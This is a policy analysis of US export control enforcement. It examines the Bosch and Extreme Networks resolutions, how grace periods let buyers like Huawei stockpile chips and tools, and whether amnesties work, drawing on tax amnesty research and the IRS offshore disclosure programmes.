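The National Security Division issued its first declination under the new policy to Bosch in June 2026. The declination letter from the Department of Justice (2026) covers the unlicensed sales to Huawei and its affiliates from about September 2020 to September 2024. The two subsidiaries, Bosch Sensortec and ETAS, sold more than $70 million of goods and made about $11.4 million in pre-tax profit. The letter describes Bosch's compliance staff as "ill-equipped" to advise on the rule for foreign-made products. Other companies had pointed out several times that the rule might apply, but the sales continued.

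Bosch reported to prosecutors and BIS before finishing its own investigation. It also added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. Prosecutors declined to prosecute, citing both steps, Bosch's cooperation and the BIS penalty of $36,184,680. Bosch had to surrender the whole profit, $11,430,098, but prosecutors credited $7,829,069 of what it was paying BIS toward that amount. The declination added $3.6 million to the BIS penalty, for a total of about $39.8 million. Prosecutors can reopen the case if they learn something that changes their assessment, and the declination letter does not protect individuals.

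The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says the case had no aggravating circumstances. That is surprising because the case involved four years of sales to Huawei, and the 2019 list of aggravating factors included both a buyer of heightened concern and a significant profit. The department may have given more weight to the apparent lack of intent, but it did not explain its conclusion. Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) still treats scale and duration as central, and a company with similar sales would be unwise to assume that these factors no longer matter.

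### Extreme Networks

Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, got the first near-miss agreement on 27 October 2026. Between March 2018 and March 2022 its Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders for a Moscow plant that makes anti-aircraft missiles and belongs to a sanctioned company. The sales came to less than $500,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

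Staff in Russia hid the buyer, a missile maker, by entering another company's name in the customer database. But according to Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026), seven of the nine orders that the Treasury examined carried the missile maker's email addresses or its Moscow office address. When Extreme's compliance staff asked a distributor for the buyer's website, the distributor twice sent them the missile maker's. The distributor then said this was a mistake, and Extreme approved the orders.

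An internal whistleblower raised part of the problem in April 2022, and Extreme investigated with outside lawyers. It reopened the investigation some months later after further allegations, and was still investigating in October when a journalist called about signs of wilful misconduct. Extreme reported to the National Security Division a few days before the article appeared. Prosecutors decided that this was too late for a declination because publication was imminent, but they gave significant weight to the earlier investigations.

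Extreme paid a criminal fine of $487,860.92 and forfeited the same amount, about $975,722 in all. The agreement runs for three years, although the policy says near-miss agreements should be shorter than that. The agreement requires Extreme to keep cooperating, file reports and certify its compliance, and it does not protect individuals.

The Treasury treated the same disclosure as voluntary. It considered the case egregious and set the base penalty at half the $3,399,300 statutory maximum, then reduced that by 10 per cent to $1,529,685. It counted the criminal fine towards this sum, so Extreme owed the Treasury a further $1,041,824.

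| | Bosch | Extreme Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Over $70 million | Under $500,000 |
| Gains surrendered | $11.4 million | $0.49 million |
| Criminal fine | None | $0.49 million |
| Civil penalty | $36.2 million (BIS) | $1.53 million (Treasury) |
| Credit between agencies | $7.8 million | $0.49 million |
| Total paid | $39.8 million | $2.0 million |
| Total compared with sales | Just over half | More than four times |

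Extreme paid far more in proportion to its sales, mainly because of how the maximum sanctions penalty is set rather than because it was late. That maximum is at least $377,700 for each violation, however small the order, and Extreme had nine violations.

### What being late cost

The criminal fine did not increase Extreme's total, because the Treasury subtracted the fine from its own penalty. If Extreme had reported in time and received a declination, it would have owed the Treasury the full $1,529,685. It might have surrendered only its profit, as Bosch did, which would have saved it at most $487,861. Apart from that, reporting late left Extreme with three years of obligations and a criminal resolution on its record, which will probably make a declination harder to get if it breaks the law again before late 2031.

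This gives a company little financial reason to report quickly. A company in Extreme's position would have paid at least $1.5 million if it reported at once and $2.0 million if it waited for the journalist. If it could be sure of such a warning, and of the same leniency afterwards, waiting would have been cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure was above about 75 per cent.

No company can be sure of either. The first sign of trouble may be a subpoena, and prosecutors gave Extreme credit because it had been investigating since April. They should require the same of other companies. A company that knew about the sales and did nothing until a reporter called should not get near-miss terms, or the terms will reward waiting. It would also help if the Treasury stopped crediting fines that companies received for reporting late.

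The two cases differ in more than timing. Extreme's staff hid a missile maker's involvement, whereas Bosch's compliance staff misunderstood a complicated rule, so Extreme might not have received a declination even if it had reported in April. But prosecutors gave lateness as the reason it did not receive one, so a company should report when it has credible evidence of a violation, without waiting for the investigation to end. Extreme reported about six months after the first allegation, which would also have missed the 120-day limit that now applies when a whistleblower has gone to the government.

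How soon a company must report is less clear. Prosecutors called Bosch's report timely but did not publish when Bosch found the problem or when it reported it, so other companies have no benchmark. Prosecutors could easily fix this by including both dates in each declination letter.

Early reports will sometimes be wrong. In a securities filing, Extreme blamed a Russian distributor and a former employee who had gone to work there, according to CRN's *Extreme Networks Says IT Gear Sold To Russian Weapons Maker By Distributor*. Investigators later concluded that Extreme's own Russian staff had hidden the buyer. If agencies want reports before the facts are settled, they have to let companies correct honest mistakes without treating them as false statements.

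### Whether presumed declination makes wilful violations cheap

A company that can count on a declination might deliberately break the law. If surrendering the profit were the only consequence, it could make the illegal sale, keep the money if nobody noticed, and hand it back if trouble seemed likely. It would never end up worse off than if it had obeyed the law. A penalty equal to the gain deters only if the company always pays it, so the usual reply that the company forfeits its gains does not answer this objection.

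The timing rule partly answers the objection because it denies a declination to a company that waits until exposure is imminent. Prosecutors enforced it against Extreme even though the company had been investigating in good faith. But a company may sense trouble well before exposure is imminent, for instance when its distributor hires a criminal lawyer.

Bosch paid about three and a half times its pre-tax profit, nearly all of it in the BIS civil penalty. Prosecutors added less than a third of that profit. So a company that receives a declination pays little only if the civil penalty is low, and BIS has wide discretion over that penalty. Prosecutors named the BIS penalty among their reasons for declining, and they should treat it as a condition of declining. A company that sold deliberately and faced only a small civil fine should not also escape charges.

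However, the Bosch case is a poor test of how prosecutors would treat a deliberate violation. The company maintained that its mistakes were not wilful, and prosecutors closed the case without deciding whether they were. If Bosch was right, it had committed no crime and paid an extra $3.6 million for certainty. That may be a fair price, but the case suggests that some declinations will go to companies that prosecutors could not have convicted.

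Extreme comes closer, since some of its employees did act deliberately. The company lost money on the sales, since it paid more than four times what it had received from them. It is less clear that the employees ended up worse off. The agreement leaves them open to prosecution, but they were in Russia, where US prosecutors can hardly reach them. The threat of individual liability is just as weak for a reseller's staff in any country that won't extradite them.

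Individuals in the United States can be prosecuted even when the organization that discloses the violation is not. The Department of Justice's *In re Universities Space Research Association* records that an employee named Soong used an intermediary to hide the export and fabricated evidence that he had checked the buyer. His employer reported him and was not charged, but he was sentenced to 20 months in prison. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Prompt Cooperation Spares Company from Prosecution in Case Involving Illegal Exports* reports that individuals were also convicted in the biochemical company's case.

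A declination makes most sense when an employee breaks the law without the company's knowledge and the company reports him, as happened in both cases. The risk is greater when senior managers order the sale, because they also decide whether to report it and can wait until the danger is obvious. They would be reporting themselves as well, and a promise to the company gives them little reason to do that. The 2019 policy counted senior managers' involvement against the company, and the Justice Department should put that back in writing.

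## Choosing a start date and a grace period for a new rule

A grace period can prevent some violations, whereas reduced penalties apply only after a firm has broken a rule. But a grace period also gives buyers time to stockpile, so the drafter has to decide how long to wait before the rule takes effect and what to allow in the meantime.

### Four ways to phase in a rule

A rule that takes effect immediately gives buyers the least time to stockpile. This protects the purpose of the control but is hard on exporters, who may have goods awaiting shipment and staff who have not read the rule. Buyers can still stockpile if they guess that a rule is coming. Investors often fail to anticipate one. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* that the shares of affected suppliers showed no abnormal returns in the ten days before the US government listed their Chinese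 customers. But a customer worried about being listed may have been placing extra orders for a year by then.

A savings clause lets shipments already under way finish under the old rule, so exporters and carriers don't have to turn goods around. Few goods escape the new rule this way, because only so much can be in transit on one day. A shipper can abuse the clause by rushing goods to port when news of a rule leaks, or by backdating an order. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 limits this abuse with an end date. Shipments en route on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

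Some savings clauses also cover goods still in production, which protects manufacturers of custom products that may have no other buyer. These clauses exempt more goods from the rule, since a factory can hold months of output, and they reward a buyer that gets production started just before the rule appears.

A delayed compliance date lets all business, including new orders, continue until a set day. In 2020 BIS widened its licence requirements for sales to military users in China, Russia and Venezuela. It published the rule on 28 April, to take effect on 29 June, according to Visual Compliance. Exporters had two months to work out which of their Chinese customers counted as "military end users", a category that was new for China. Such a delay suits firms that have to build screening systems, but it also gives buyers the most freedom to stockpile. Exporters can also abuse the delay by doing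 nothing in the hope that the government will withdraw the rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

A temporary general licence usually lasts longest but covers only the kinds of dealing it lists. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, it issued a 90-day licence that let firms keep Huawei's existing networks running and support phones already in use. This protected telephone companies and phone owners who had bought the equipment lawfully. The drawback was that Huawei kept its customers. A supplier could also pass off an upgrade as maintenance, and a telephone company that expected another extension had little reason to replace its equipment. BIS extended the licence repeatedly, and it ran for nearly 15 months, until 13 August 2020, according to the law firm Skadden (2020). BIS then ended the permissions for networks and phones but kept the one for work on technical standards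 (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*).

### How much a buyer can stockpile

In an illustrative case, a buyer needs 1,000 chips a month, and its suppliers can ship 4,000 a month. The government announces a ban with a four-month grace period. The buyer takes all 16,000 chips, uses 4,000 during the grace period and stores 12,000. The stored chips last another year, so the buyer first runs short about sixteen months after the announcement.

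If *G* is the length of the grace period, *S* is the number of chips suppliers can ship each month and *n* is the number the buyer needs, the buyer runs short after

*G* × *S* / *n*.

Each month of grace therefore delays this ban's effect by four months. A cap on purchases works by lowering *S*. The table compares no cap, a cap at the buyer's past volume of 1,000 a month, and a looser cap at 1.5 times that volume.

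| Grace period | Spare chips, no cap | Buyer runs short, no cap | Cap at 1.5 times past volume | Cap at past volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3,000 | After 4 months | After 1.5 months | After 1 month |
| 2 months | 6,000 | After 8 months | After 3 months | After 2 months |
| 4 months | 12,000 | After 16 months | After 6 months | After 4 months |
| 6 months | 18,000 | After 24 months | After 9 months | After 6 months |

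The cost of holding the chips is unlikely to deter the buyer. If each chip costs $20,000 and the buyer borrows at 10 per cent a year, the interest on the 12,000 spare chips comes to about $16 million over the sixteen months, or roughly $1,300 per chip, which is less than 7 per cent of its price. Growth is a bigger problem. If the buyer's needs double when the grace period ends, the spare chips last only six months, and by then its competitors may be using a better chip.

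A cap at past volumes prevents a stockpile only if the buyer hasn't already started one. Suppose the buyer saw the ban coming and raised its orders to 3,000 chips a month for the three months before the announcement, which left it with 6,000 spare chips. If BIS bases the cap on those three months, the buyer can keep buying 3,000 a month through the grace period and won't run short for eighteen months, longer than an ordinary buyer would last with no cap. If BIS uses the previous year's volumes instead, the buyer runs short after ten months.

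### Huawei's 120 days

The best-known case of a buyer using a grace period began on 15 May 2020, when BIS required foreign factories that used American equipment to get a licence before supplying chips made to Huawei's designs. This mattered most to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. The rule took effect at once for new production (Federal Register, 2020), but chips already in production could go to Huawei without a licence until 14 September, about 120 days later.

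TSMC stopped processing new Huawei orders on 15 May, according to Frumusanu (2020) in *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*, so Huawei could not use the grace period to order more chips from it. But Huawei had placed a $700 million order with TSMC the week before the rule, according to Taiwanese media reports cited in The Financial Express' *Huawei to stockpile more chips as US tightens technology restrictions*. A Commerce official told Export Compliance Daily that a chip qualified if "a production step" had begun by 15 May, which would have made it worth starting as many chips as possible by that date.

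In August BIS extended the control to chips that Huawei bought off the shelf. The new rule took effect on 17 August, and goods already in production had to ship by the same September deadline, as JD Supra reported. That gave suppliers four weeks, much less than the May rule had. Some agreed to send half-finished or untested chips to meet the deadline, according to The Standard's *Huawei launches chip hunt as TSMC pulls plug*. In the August rule, BIS also stated expressly that the control covered unfinished wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. The law firm Paul Hastings thought this was aimed at manufacturers that had read the May rule as letting them supply wafers.

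Neither company appears to have published what Huawei bought during the window, but TSMC's revenue allows a rough estimate. According to Zhu (2021), China's share of that revenue fell from 22 per cent in the last quarter of 2019 to 6 per cent in the last quarter of 2020, after shipments to Huawei had stopped. TSMC's quarterly revenue from China fell by about $1.7 billion. If Huawei accounted for the whole drop, four months of purchases at the earlier pace would have come to about $2.3 billion.

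Any rush orders would have come on top of that. TSMC's total revenue grew by nearly 17 per cent, also about $1.7 billion, between the second and third quarters of 2020, but Huawei was probably not the only reason. In TSMC's *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), managers attributed the growth to 5G phones, high-performance computing and connected devices, and expected customers in general to hold more stock than usual.

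Huawei built up much of its stockpile before the window opened. It began buying extra chips at the end of 2018, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020). The article also says Huawei spent CNY 167.4 billion on stockpiles in 2019, but this looks like a misreading, because the figure matches the value of Huawei's entire inventory at the end of 2019, including finished products, in its *2020 Annual Report*. Raw materials, the category most likely to contain stored chips, made up CNY 58.5 billion of that. They rose by 52 per cent in 2020, to CNY 89.2 billion, while stocks of finished goods fell by a third.

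Fortune (2021) attributes a 61.5 per cent fall in Huawei's operating cash flow to the rush for chips. The accounts suggest a less direct link, because total inventories hardly changed and Huawei owed its suppliers CNY 63 billion less at the end of 2020 than a year earlier. It may have been paying for chips it had bought in 2019.

The stockpile helped Huawei's base-station business far more than its phone business. TSMC raised output from late 2019 and shipped more than two million of Huawei's chips for 5G base stations before the deadline, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Huawei told Chinese network operators that its stock would last through 2021 and beyond. But TSMC delivered perhaps 8.8 million of the 15 million processors that Huawei had ordered for its most advanced phones, according to leaked figures in PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei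 in a bind*. Huawei had shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 (Fortune (2020)). In terms of the formula, *S*/*n* was much higher for base-station chips than for phone chips, because a factory could make base-station chips much faster than Huawei used them.

A stockpile may also lack some of the parts a product needs. Stored processors, for example, are of little use to a company that can't get the radio chips that go with them. Huawei's inventory write-downs tripled to CNY 11.3 billion in 2020, partly because it held materials that it might no longer be able to use in production.

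### Chinese purchases ahead of the controls of 2022 to 2024

Chinese chipmakers also bought machines before BIS imposed restrictions. A supplier told Nikkei, in an article carried by KrASIA, that SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, ordered more equipment in 2020 than its expansion plans required. SMIC raised its planned capital spending for the year from $3.1 billion to $6.7 billion, though one of its chief executives denied that it was stockpiling. BIS put the company on the Entity List that December.

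The United States imposed its first broad controls on chipmaking tools in October 2022. It announced tighter rules in October 2023, and they took effect in November, according to Display Daily's *China Sees Jump in Semiconductor Equipment Imports Amid Latest US Export Controls*. China imported $4.3 billion of tools in October 2023, up nearly 80 per cent from a year earlier, the journalist Ann Cao reported. The jump is only limited evidence that buyers rushed to beat the start date, because the first controls hit in October 2022, which makes that month a poor baseline. Chipmaking machines also take months to build, so buyers had probably ordered most of these before the announcement.

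A comparison over several months is more convincing. China imported $18 billion of tools in the first seven months of 2023 (Mobile World Live) and nearly $40 billion in the whole year (Tsui, 2024, *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports*). If the two figures cover the same machines, average monthly imports rose from about $2.6 billion to $4.4 billion in the last five months. At the earlier pace, China would have imported about $9 billion less in those five months. That figure overstates the stockpiling, since some of the extra machines went into new factories.

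The surge continued into 2024, with imports reaching $25.9 billion in the first seven months. That was 44 per cent more than in the same months of 2023, but only 20 per cent more than in 2022. The 44 per cent rise partly reflects weak imports in early 2023.

Dutch customs controls were tightening as well, and Chinese imports of lithography machines from the Netherlands rose by 1,050 per cent in December 2023 (Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions*). These machines print circuit patterns onto silicon and cost tens of millions of euros each, so a few deliveries can sharply raise a monthly total. But the economist Sander Tordoir attributed the surge to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up" (Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*).

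CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* treats early buying as the most likely explanation, because Chinese customers appeared to be stockpiling machines. In July 2024 the heads of two European toolmakers, ASML and ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and a manager at the American toolmaker Lam Research described customers building up stock. The main rival explanation is that China was simply building factories. Its government had subsidised the industry for years, and the three largest American toolmakers had seen faster growth in China than elsewhere every year since 2016, before most of the controls existed. But machines bought for new factories would have been installed, and it is hard to see why so many would be sitting unused unless they were bought early. Nobody has published a count of the unused machines.

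The evidence for processors and memory is much poorer. Chinese firms were reportedly hoarding chips in 2024 ahead of expected limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need (Deng, *Tech war*). China's chip imports that year rose by 10.4 per cent in value, to $385 billion, and by 14.6 per cent in volume, to 549 billion chips (South China Morning Post). The average imported chip therefore cost about 70 cents, slightly less than the year before. Heavy buying of expensive processors would raise the average, but even several billion dollars' worth would hardly show in a total this large. Some of the growth was also recovery from a cyclical downturn, as import volume had fallen by 26.5 per cent in early 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

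### What a grace period is for

Even so, BIS should not always put a new rule into effect immediately. Firms that have no time to adapt make honest mistakes, and each mistake can lead to a disclosure that BIS staff have to read.

Stranded goods are also a loss, because a chip made to Huawei's design has no other customer. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS said the 2020 window was meant to avoid harming foreign factories that had already started production. These factories were mostly in places friendly to the United States, and they had broken no rule. An allied manufacturer that has to scrap months of work because American law changed has a reason to buy its next machines elsewhere.

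Allied governments need time to pass matching rules, which can create an unintended grace period. If the United States bans exports of a machine in October and an ally that makes a substitute follows in July, the buyer has nine months to order the substitute.

Firms also need time to build customer screening, and spending more money cannot speed that up much. But they can do this without making new sales to the buyers the rule targets. BIS could ban these sales immediately and promise not to penalise honest mistakes made in the first 60 days if firms report them promptly. This would give careful firms most of the benefit of a grace period while barely helping the buyers, because deliberate sales would remain illegal. The promise would have to exclude firms that ignored obvious warning signs, and it would not help a factory with half-made chips.

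### What the drafter has to decide

The right length for a grace period depends on what the exporter has to finish. Goods at sea need a few weeks, a chip in production needs until it is finished, and a telephone company may need a year to replace a network. A single deadline has to be long enough for the slowest of these, which gives buyers the whole period to place new orders. It is better to stop new orders immediately and set a separate deadline for each kind of unfinished business. BIS came close to this in May 2020. Its main mistake was to exempt anything in production on the day of the rule, including goods from a $700 million order placed the week before. A cut-off a month or two earlier would have excluded such orders without punishing anyone for placing them, since it would only have limited an exemption.

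Where new sales have to continue, BIS should cap their volume. It can apply the cap to each supplier separately, so that no supplier sells a buyer more than it did before. The caps then add up to the buyer's old total, and BIS doesn't have to count purchases across the market. A buyer that is growing for innocent reasons will need more than the caps allow, and should be able to apply for a licence for the rest. A cap adds little when suppliers can barely make the product fast enough to meet demand.

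Registration makes the cap enforceable. To use the grace period, the exporter would have to tell BIS who the buyer is, who owns it, how much it bought in the past year and how much it already holds. Without this, a buyer could get around the cap by setting up a new company each month. In the earlier example, BIS would learn about the 6,000 spare chips the buyer had stored before the announcement. If BIS then refused further sales, the buyer would run short after six months instead of ten. Inspectors could also use the register as a list of places to check later. BIS is short of the staff needed to run a register, so registration makes sense only for products worth hoarding.

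Announcing a rule in advance usually gets the details right, because firms point out mistakes in time to fix them. It also lengthens the grace period. Three months of public comment before the four-month period in the example would delay the shortage from sixteen months to twenty-eight. US law lets BIS skip advance comment, and in May 2020 it invited comments for 60 days after the rule had taken effect. Taking comments afterward should be the normal approach for anything a buyer can stockpile. Consulting first risks much less for repairs and technical support, which a buyer can't store.

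Regular updates encourage buyers to stockpile, just as an announcement does. CSIS notes that the US government has said since 2022 that it will revise its chip controls every year, so a Chinese chipmaker has reason to buy early even without knowing what the next rule will contain. If BIS already expects to restrict a product, it could temporarily cap exports at past volumes while it works out the permanent rule.

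## Deciding whether to offer an amnesty

A grace period doesn't help firms that have already broken a rule. If there are many such firms, the government can wait for each one to use the standing discount for self-disclosure, or it can offer an amnesty. An amnesty covers one class of past violations and closes on a set date. Its terms are usually better than normal, and governments often promise tougher enforcement afterwards.

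Export control agencies have hardly ever offered amnesties, so most of the evidence comes from tax amnesties. These typically last two or three months and waive fines but not the tax itself, according to Erdogdu (2022).

### Why anyone accepts

A taxpayer who hid income presumably thought the risk was worth taking, and the risk is usually no higher a few months later, so something else has to change before an amnesty appeals to them.

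Andreoni (1991), in *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty*, suggests that some taxpayers confess because they suffer a loss after filing a false return. Being poorer makes them less willing to take risks, so the chance of an audit that they once accepted now frightens them. The amnesty works as a kind of insurance. Because people know about it in advance, those who might use it evade more, but when they confess the government recovers the tax they would have evaded anyway as well as the extra.

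In a simplified version of Andreoni's example, 100 taxpayers could each gain $1,000 on average by evading, and 60 of them do, which costs the government $60,000. With an amnesty that is always open, all 100 evade, but the 50 who have bad luck confess and pay their tax, so the loss falls to $50,000. If only 30 had been evading before the amnesty, the loss would have risen from $30,000 to $50,000. So in this example the amnesty raises revenue only if more than half of taxpayers were already evading.

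For export controls the example looks much worse. Violations rise from 60 to 100, and the 50 confessions bring no chips back.

In *The Economics of Tax Amnesties*, Malik and Schwab (1991) assume that people filing a tax return do not yet know how much evasion will bother them. Some later wish they had been more honest, and an amnesty lets them report the missing income. But the more likely an amnesty is, the less income people report in the first place.

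Suppose a taxpayer owes $1,000, and the risk of an audit makes evasion cost $300 on average. Evading also has an even chance of causing distress as bad as losing $1,500. Evasion then costs $1,050 on average, so the taxpayer pays. If an amnesty is certain, a distressed evader can pay the $1,000 later instead of bearing the distress and the audit risk, and the average cost of evasion drops to $650. With these invented numbers, the taxpayer switches to evasion once the chance of an amnesty exceeds one in eight.

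A new owner or head of compliance may be unwilling to live with sales that the previous one approved, and a company that wants to borrow or find a buyer is less willing to carry a hidden liability. These companies would probably be the first to use an export control amnesty, but many of them would also come forward for a generous, permanent reduction in penalties for self-disclosure.

### Why an expected amnesty does harm

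Stella argues in *Do Tax Amnesties Work?* that a rational evader will confess only if detection is about to become more likely. Governments therefore promise better enforcement when they announce an amnesty. Taxpayers have heard that promise before, and no tax agency can prove within a few months that it will keep it, so few come forward. Other taxpayers also learn that the government forgives evasion, and those who expect another amnesty evade more and delay payment.

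The second effect can easily be larger, because it involves many more people. Stella cites figures from nine US states in which less than 1 per cent of taxpayers took part. If 1 per cent of taxpayers each pay an extra $1,000, the gain disappears once the others each pay about $10 less.

Expecting an amnesty could also stop firms from reporting under a standing disclosure scheme. In the example of the $10 million shipment, a firm with a 20 per cent chance of detection reports today, because reporting costs $11 million and silence costs $16 million on average. Suppose it hears that BIS may waive the fine in a year's time. Waiting carries, say, a 4 per cent risk of getting caught in the meantime, with an expected cost of $3.2 million. If the amnesty comes, reporting costs the firm $1 million, and if not, it costs $11 million. Waiting is cheaper if the firm thinks an amnesty is more than about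 29 per cent likely. An agency considering an amnesty should therefore keep quiet about it until the day it opens.

Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner explain in a post on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that beliefs of this kind can be self-fulfilling, because more evasion puts more pressure on the government to hold the amnesty people expected. They also find that recent amnesties in other US states make a state more likely to hold its own, which they attribute to taxpayers' beliefs.

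Stella sees one good argument for an amnesty. A long-term tax evader may be afraid to start reporting honestly, because a sudden jump in reported income invites questions about earlier years. Exporters can face the same problem. A firm that has shipped a product for years under the wrong classification would draw attention to all its past sales by applying for a licence now. An amnesty gives the firm a way out, but the firm will want one only if enforcement is improving enough.

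### What repeated tax amnesties achieved

Revenue from tax amnesties has been very hard to predict. Stella reports that Ireland's 1988 amnesty brought in about $770 million against an expected $45 million. Fewer than 3,000 people used France's general amnesty of 1982, and they paid only about $19 million. Andreoni's figure for Ireland is "over $144 million", so even the successes are poorly measured. Gross receipts also overstate what an amnesty gains. The US states with the biggest response let in people whose debts the tax office already knew about, and it would have collected much of that money anyway.

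The record on later compliance is mostly discouraging. Argentina had a long history of amnesties, and according to Stella, many observers thought its tax revenue fell in early 1989 partly because people expected another one. Le Borgne and Baer reviewed international experience for the International Monetary Fund in *Tax Amnesties* (2008) and concluded that successful amnesties are the exception and that the most successful relied on improving the tax office's capacity to enforce the law.

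Macho-Stadler, Olivella and Pérez-Castrillo (1999), in *Tax Amnesties In A Dynamic Model of Tax Evasion*, find that a generous tax amnesty can improve compliance for a while, but that better inspection raises it slowly and permanently. A government that offers an amnesty and improves inspection at the same time may credit the amnesty with gains that inspection would have produced without it.

### The US offshore account programmes

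The best-documented case is a series of programmes for Americans who had hidden money in foreign banks. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, offered them lower penalties and protection from prosecution if they disclosed their accounts and paid several years of back taxes with interest. The figures below come from *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The sums are what the IRS had collected by the end of 2012.

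| Programme | Open | Standard penalty on the account | Disclosures | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | January to April 2003 | None | 1,321 | $200 million |
| 2009 | March to October 2009 | 20% | 15,000 | $4.1 billion |
| 2011 | February to September 2011 | 25% | 18,000 | $1.4 billion |
| 2012 | From January 2012, no end date | 27.5% | About 5,000 by early 2013 | Not available |

The 2003 programme charged no penalty on the account and attracted the fewest people. It also targeted a different group, people who used bank cards to access their offshore money, so the comparison is rough. Still, the main difference in 2009 was that evaders had good reason to think the IRS would find them.

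In 2007 a whistleblower described how the Swiss bank UBS helped its American customers hide income. In 2008 a court allowed the IRS to demand customers' names from UBS, which eventually handed over details of about 4,450 accounts. The IRS publicised this while its 2009 disclosure programme was open. People who joined had to explain how they had hidden their money, and many named other banks and advisers. The IRS pursued those banks and used the publicity to bring in the next group, so each round of disclosures made it more likely that people who had stayed silent would be detected.

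The IRS's series of offshore disclosure programmes at least partly addressed Stella's problem, that people delay disclosure when they expect another amnesty. Another programme always followed, but someone with $1 million offshore who waited from 2009 to 2011 faced a penalty of $250,000 instead of $200,000. The IRS was less strict with small accounts and eased their terms over time.

More than 56,000 people took part in the IRS's offshore voluntary disclosure programmes between 2009 and 2018, paying $11.1 billion in taxes, interest and penalties, according to the IRS (2018). Only 600 came forward in 2017 (Accounting Today's *IRS plans to end offshore voluntary disclosure program*), and the IRS closed the last programme in September 2018.

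Most people who started reporting foreign accounts in 2009 did so outside the IRS's disclosure programme. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2019), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, estimated from tax records that the crackdown led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion. About 15,000 of them joined the programme. The rest began reporting their accounts, and some also amended old returns. They avoided the programme's penalty but risked worse treatment if the IRS noticed. People with large or Swiss accounts, who had more to fear, were more likely to join.

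Compliance improved afterwards. Johannesen and colleagues estimate that reported income from capital rose by $2 billion to $4 billion a year, worth $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in tax. But they measure the effect of the whole crackdown, and cannot tell how much of the increase would have happened without the reduced penalties. They also cite Langenmayr, who found that American deposits in offshore centres rose in 2009 relative to a comparison group, and took this as a sign that the programme encouraged evasion. Both findings could be right, since some people may have disclosed existing accounts while others opened new ones.

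Less is known about whether participants stayed honest. In 2019 the IRS began a campaign against those who had not and later sent them warning letters, according to National Law Review's *Your Offshore Voluntary Disclosure May Be Long Over* (2020). The number who relapsed does not appear to be public.

### What carries over to export controls

A tax amnesty costs the government little more than the fine, because the tax can still be collected with interest. An export control agency that offers an amnesty also gives up the fine, but it usually can't recover an exported chip, and it can't erase what a foreign engineer has learned from a technical drawing. In return, the agency gets information and sometimes the chance to stop further harm. An amnesty is therefore worth more when a firm is still supplying something, such as software updates, spare parts or rented computing power, than when it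 delivered a machine three years ago.

The IRS's method of detecting first and offering leniency second carries over well to export controls. If investigators seized the books of a reseller that had diverted servers, BIS could announce the seizure and give the reseller's suppliers three months to come forward. Most suppliers would not know what the books contained. BIS could use their reports to find other resellers that divert servers, much as the IRS moved from UBS to other banks.

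Quiet disclosure is a bigger problem in export control than in tax. A taxpayer who quietly starts reporting an account at least pays tax on it from then on. An exporter that quietly stops selling to a suspicious buyer ends its own violations, but BIS never learns who the buyer was, and another exporter may take the order.

Following up after an amnesty would also be harder for BIS than it was for the IRS. By the time the IRS closed its programme, foreign banks had begun reporting their American customers' accounts to it under a 2010 law, so detection had improved even without new IRS staff. BIS receives no similar yearly report on where each exported chip is. Compulsory location verification, which Congress was still considering in December 2026, would come closest to providing one.

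### Amnesties in export control are rare

Leaving aside the 90-day window for data centres in BIS's remote-access rule, no country appears to have held a true amnesty for violations of security export controls. Countries usually make a standing offer of leniency instead. Under India's procedure for goods with military uses, as published by Tax Management India, officials may treat voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor. Japan's trade ministry (METI) also takes self-reports into account, according to its guide to reviews of unlicensed exports, *安全保障貿易に関する無許可輸出等の事後審査について*. China's June 2026 notice on strategic minerals requires violators to report themselves and provides for lighter punishment, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade security organisation. None of these policies seems to have an end date.

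Customs law has closer examples. In 2023 India offered a one-time settlement to exporters that had imported goods with duty relief and then exported less than they had promised (Grant Thornton's *DGFT notifies procedure for applying for one-time settlement*). They could clear the default by paying the duty, according to VATupdate's *Amnesty scheme for export obligation* (2023). This was in effect a tax amnesty, since the exporters owed money and could pay it.

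China's customs rule on voluntary disclosure expires on 30 June 2027, but few firms have reason to believe that date is final. *海关新政解读* (蒋 and 熊, 2025) traces a series of such rules issued in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025. The latest also extends the previous six-month limit for disclosing some violations without punishment, so a firm that missed one deadline would have done well to wait for the next rule.

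South Korea's amnesties for chemical firms may be the most useful precedent, because the firms had broken registration and permit rules rather than failed to pay a tax. In November 2017 the government opened a six-month amnesty because many small firms did not understand the procedures and were afraid to report themselves, according to 손 (Son), a Korean legal journalist. In 2025 it offered another, under a related law, to firms that had failed to register chemicals (ChemRadar's *South Korea Introduces K-REACH Grace Period Policy* (2025)). The first amnesty had a good reason, but after two in eight years, firms may expect a third.

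### When an amnesty is defensible

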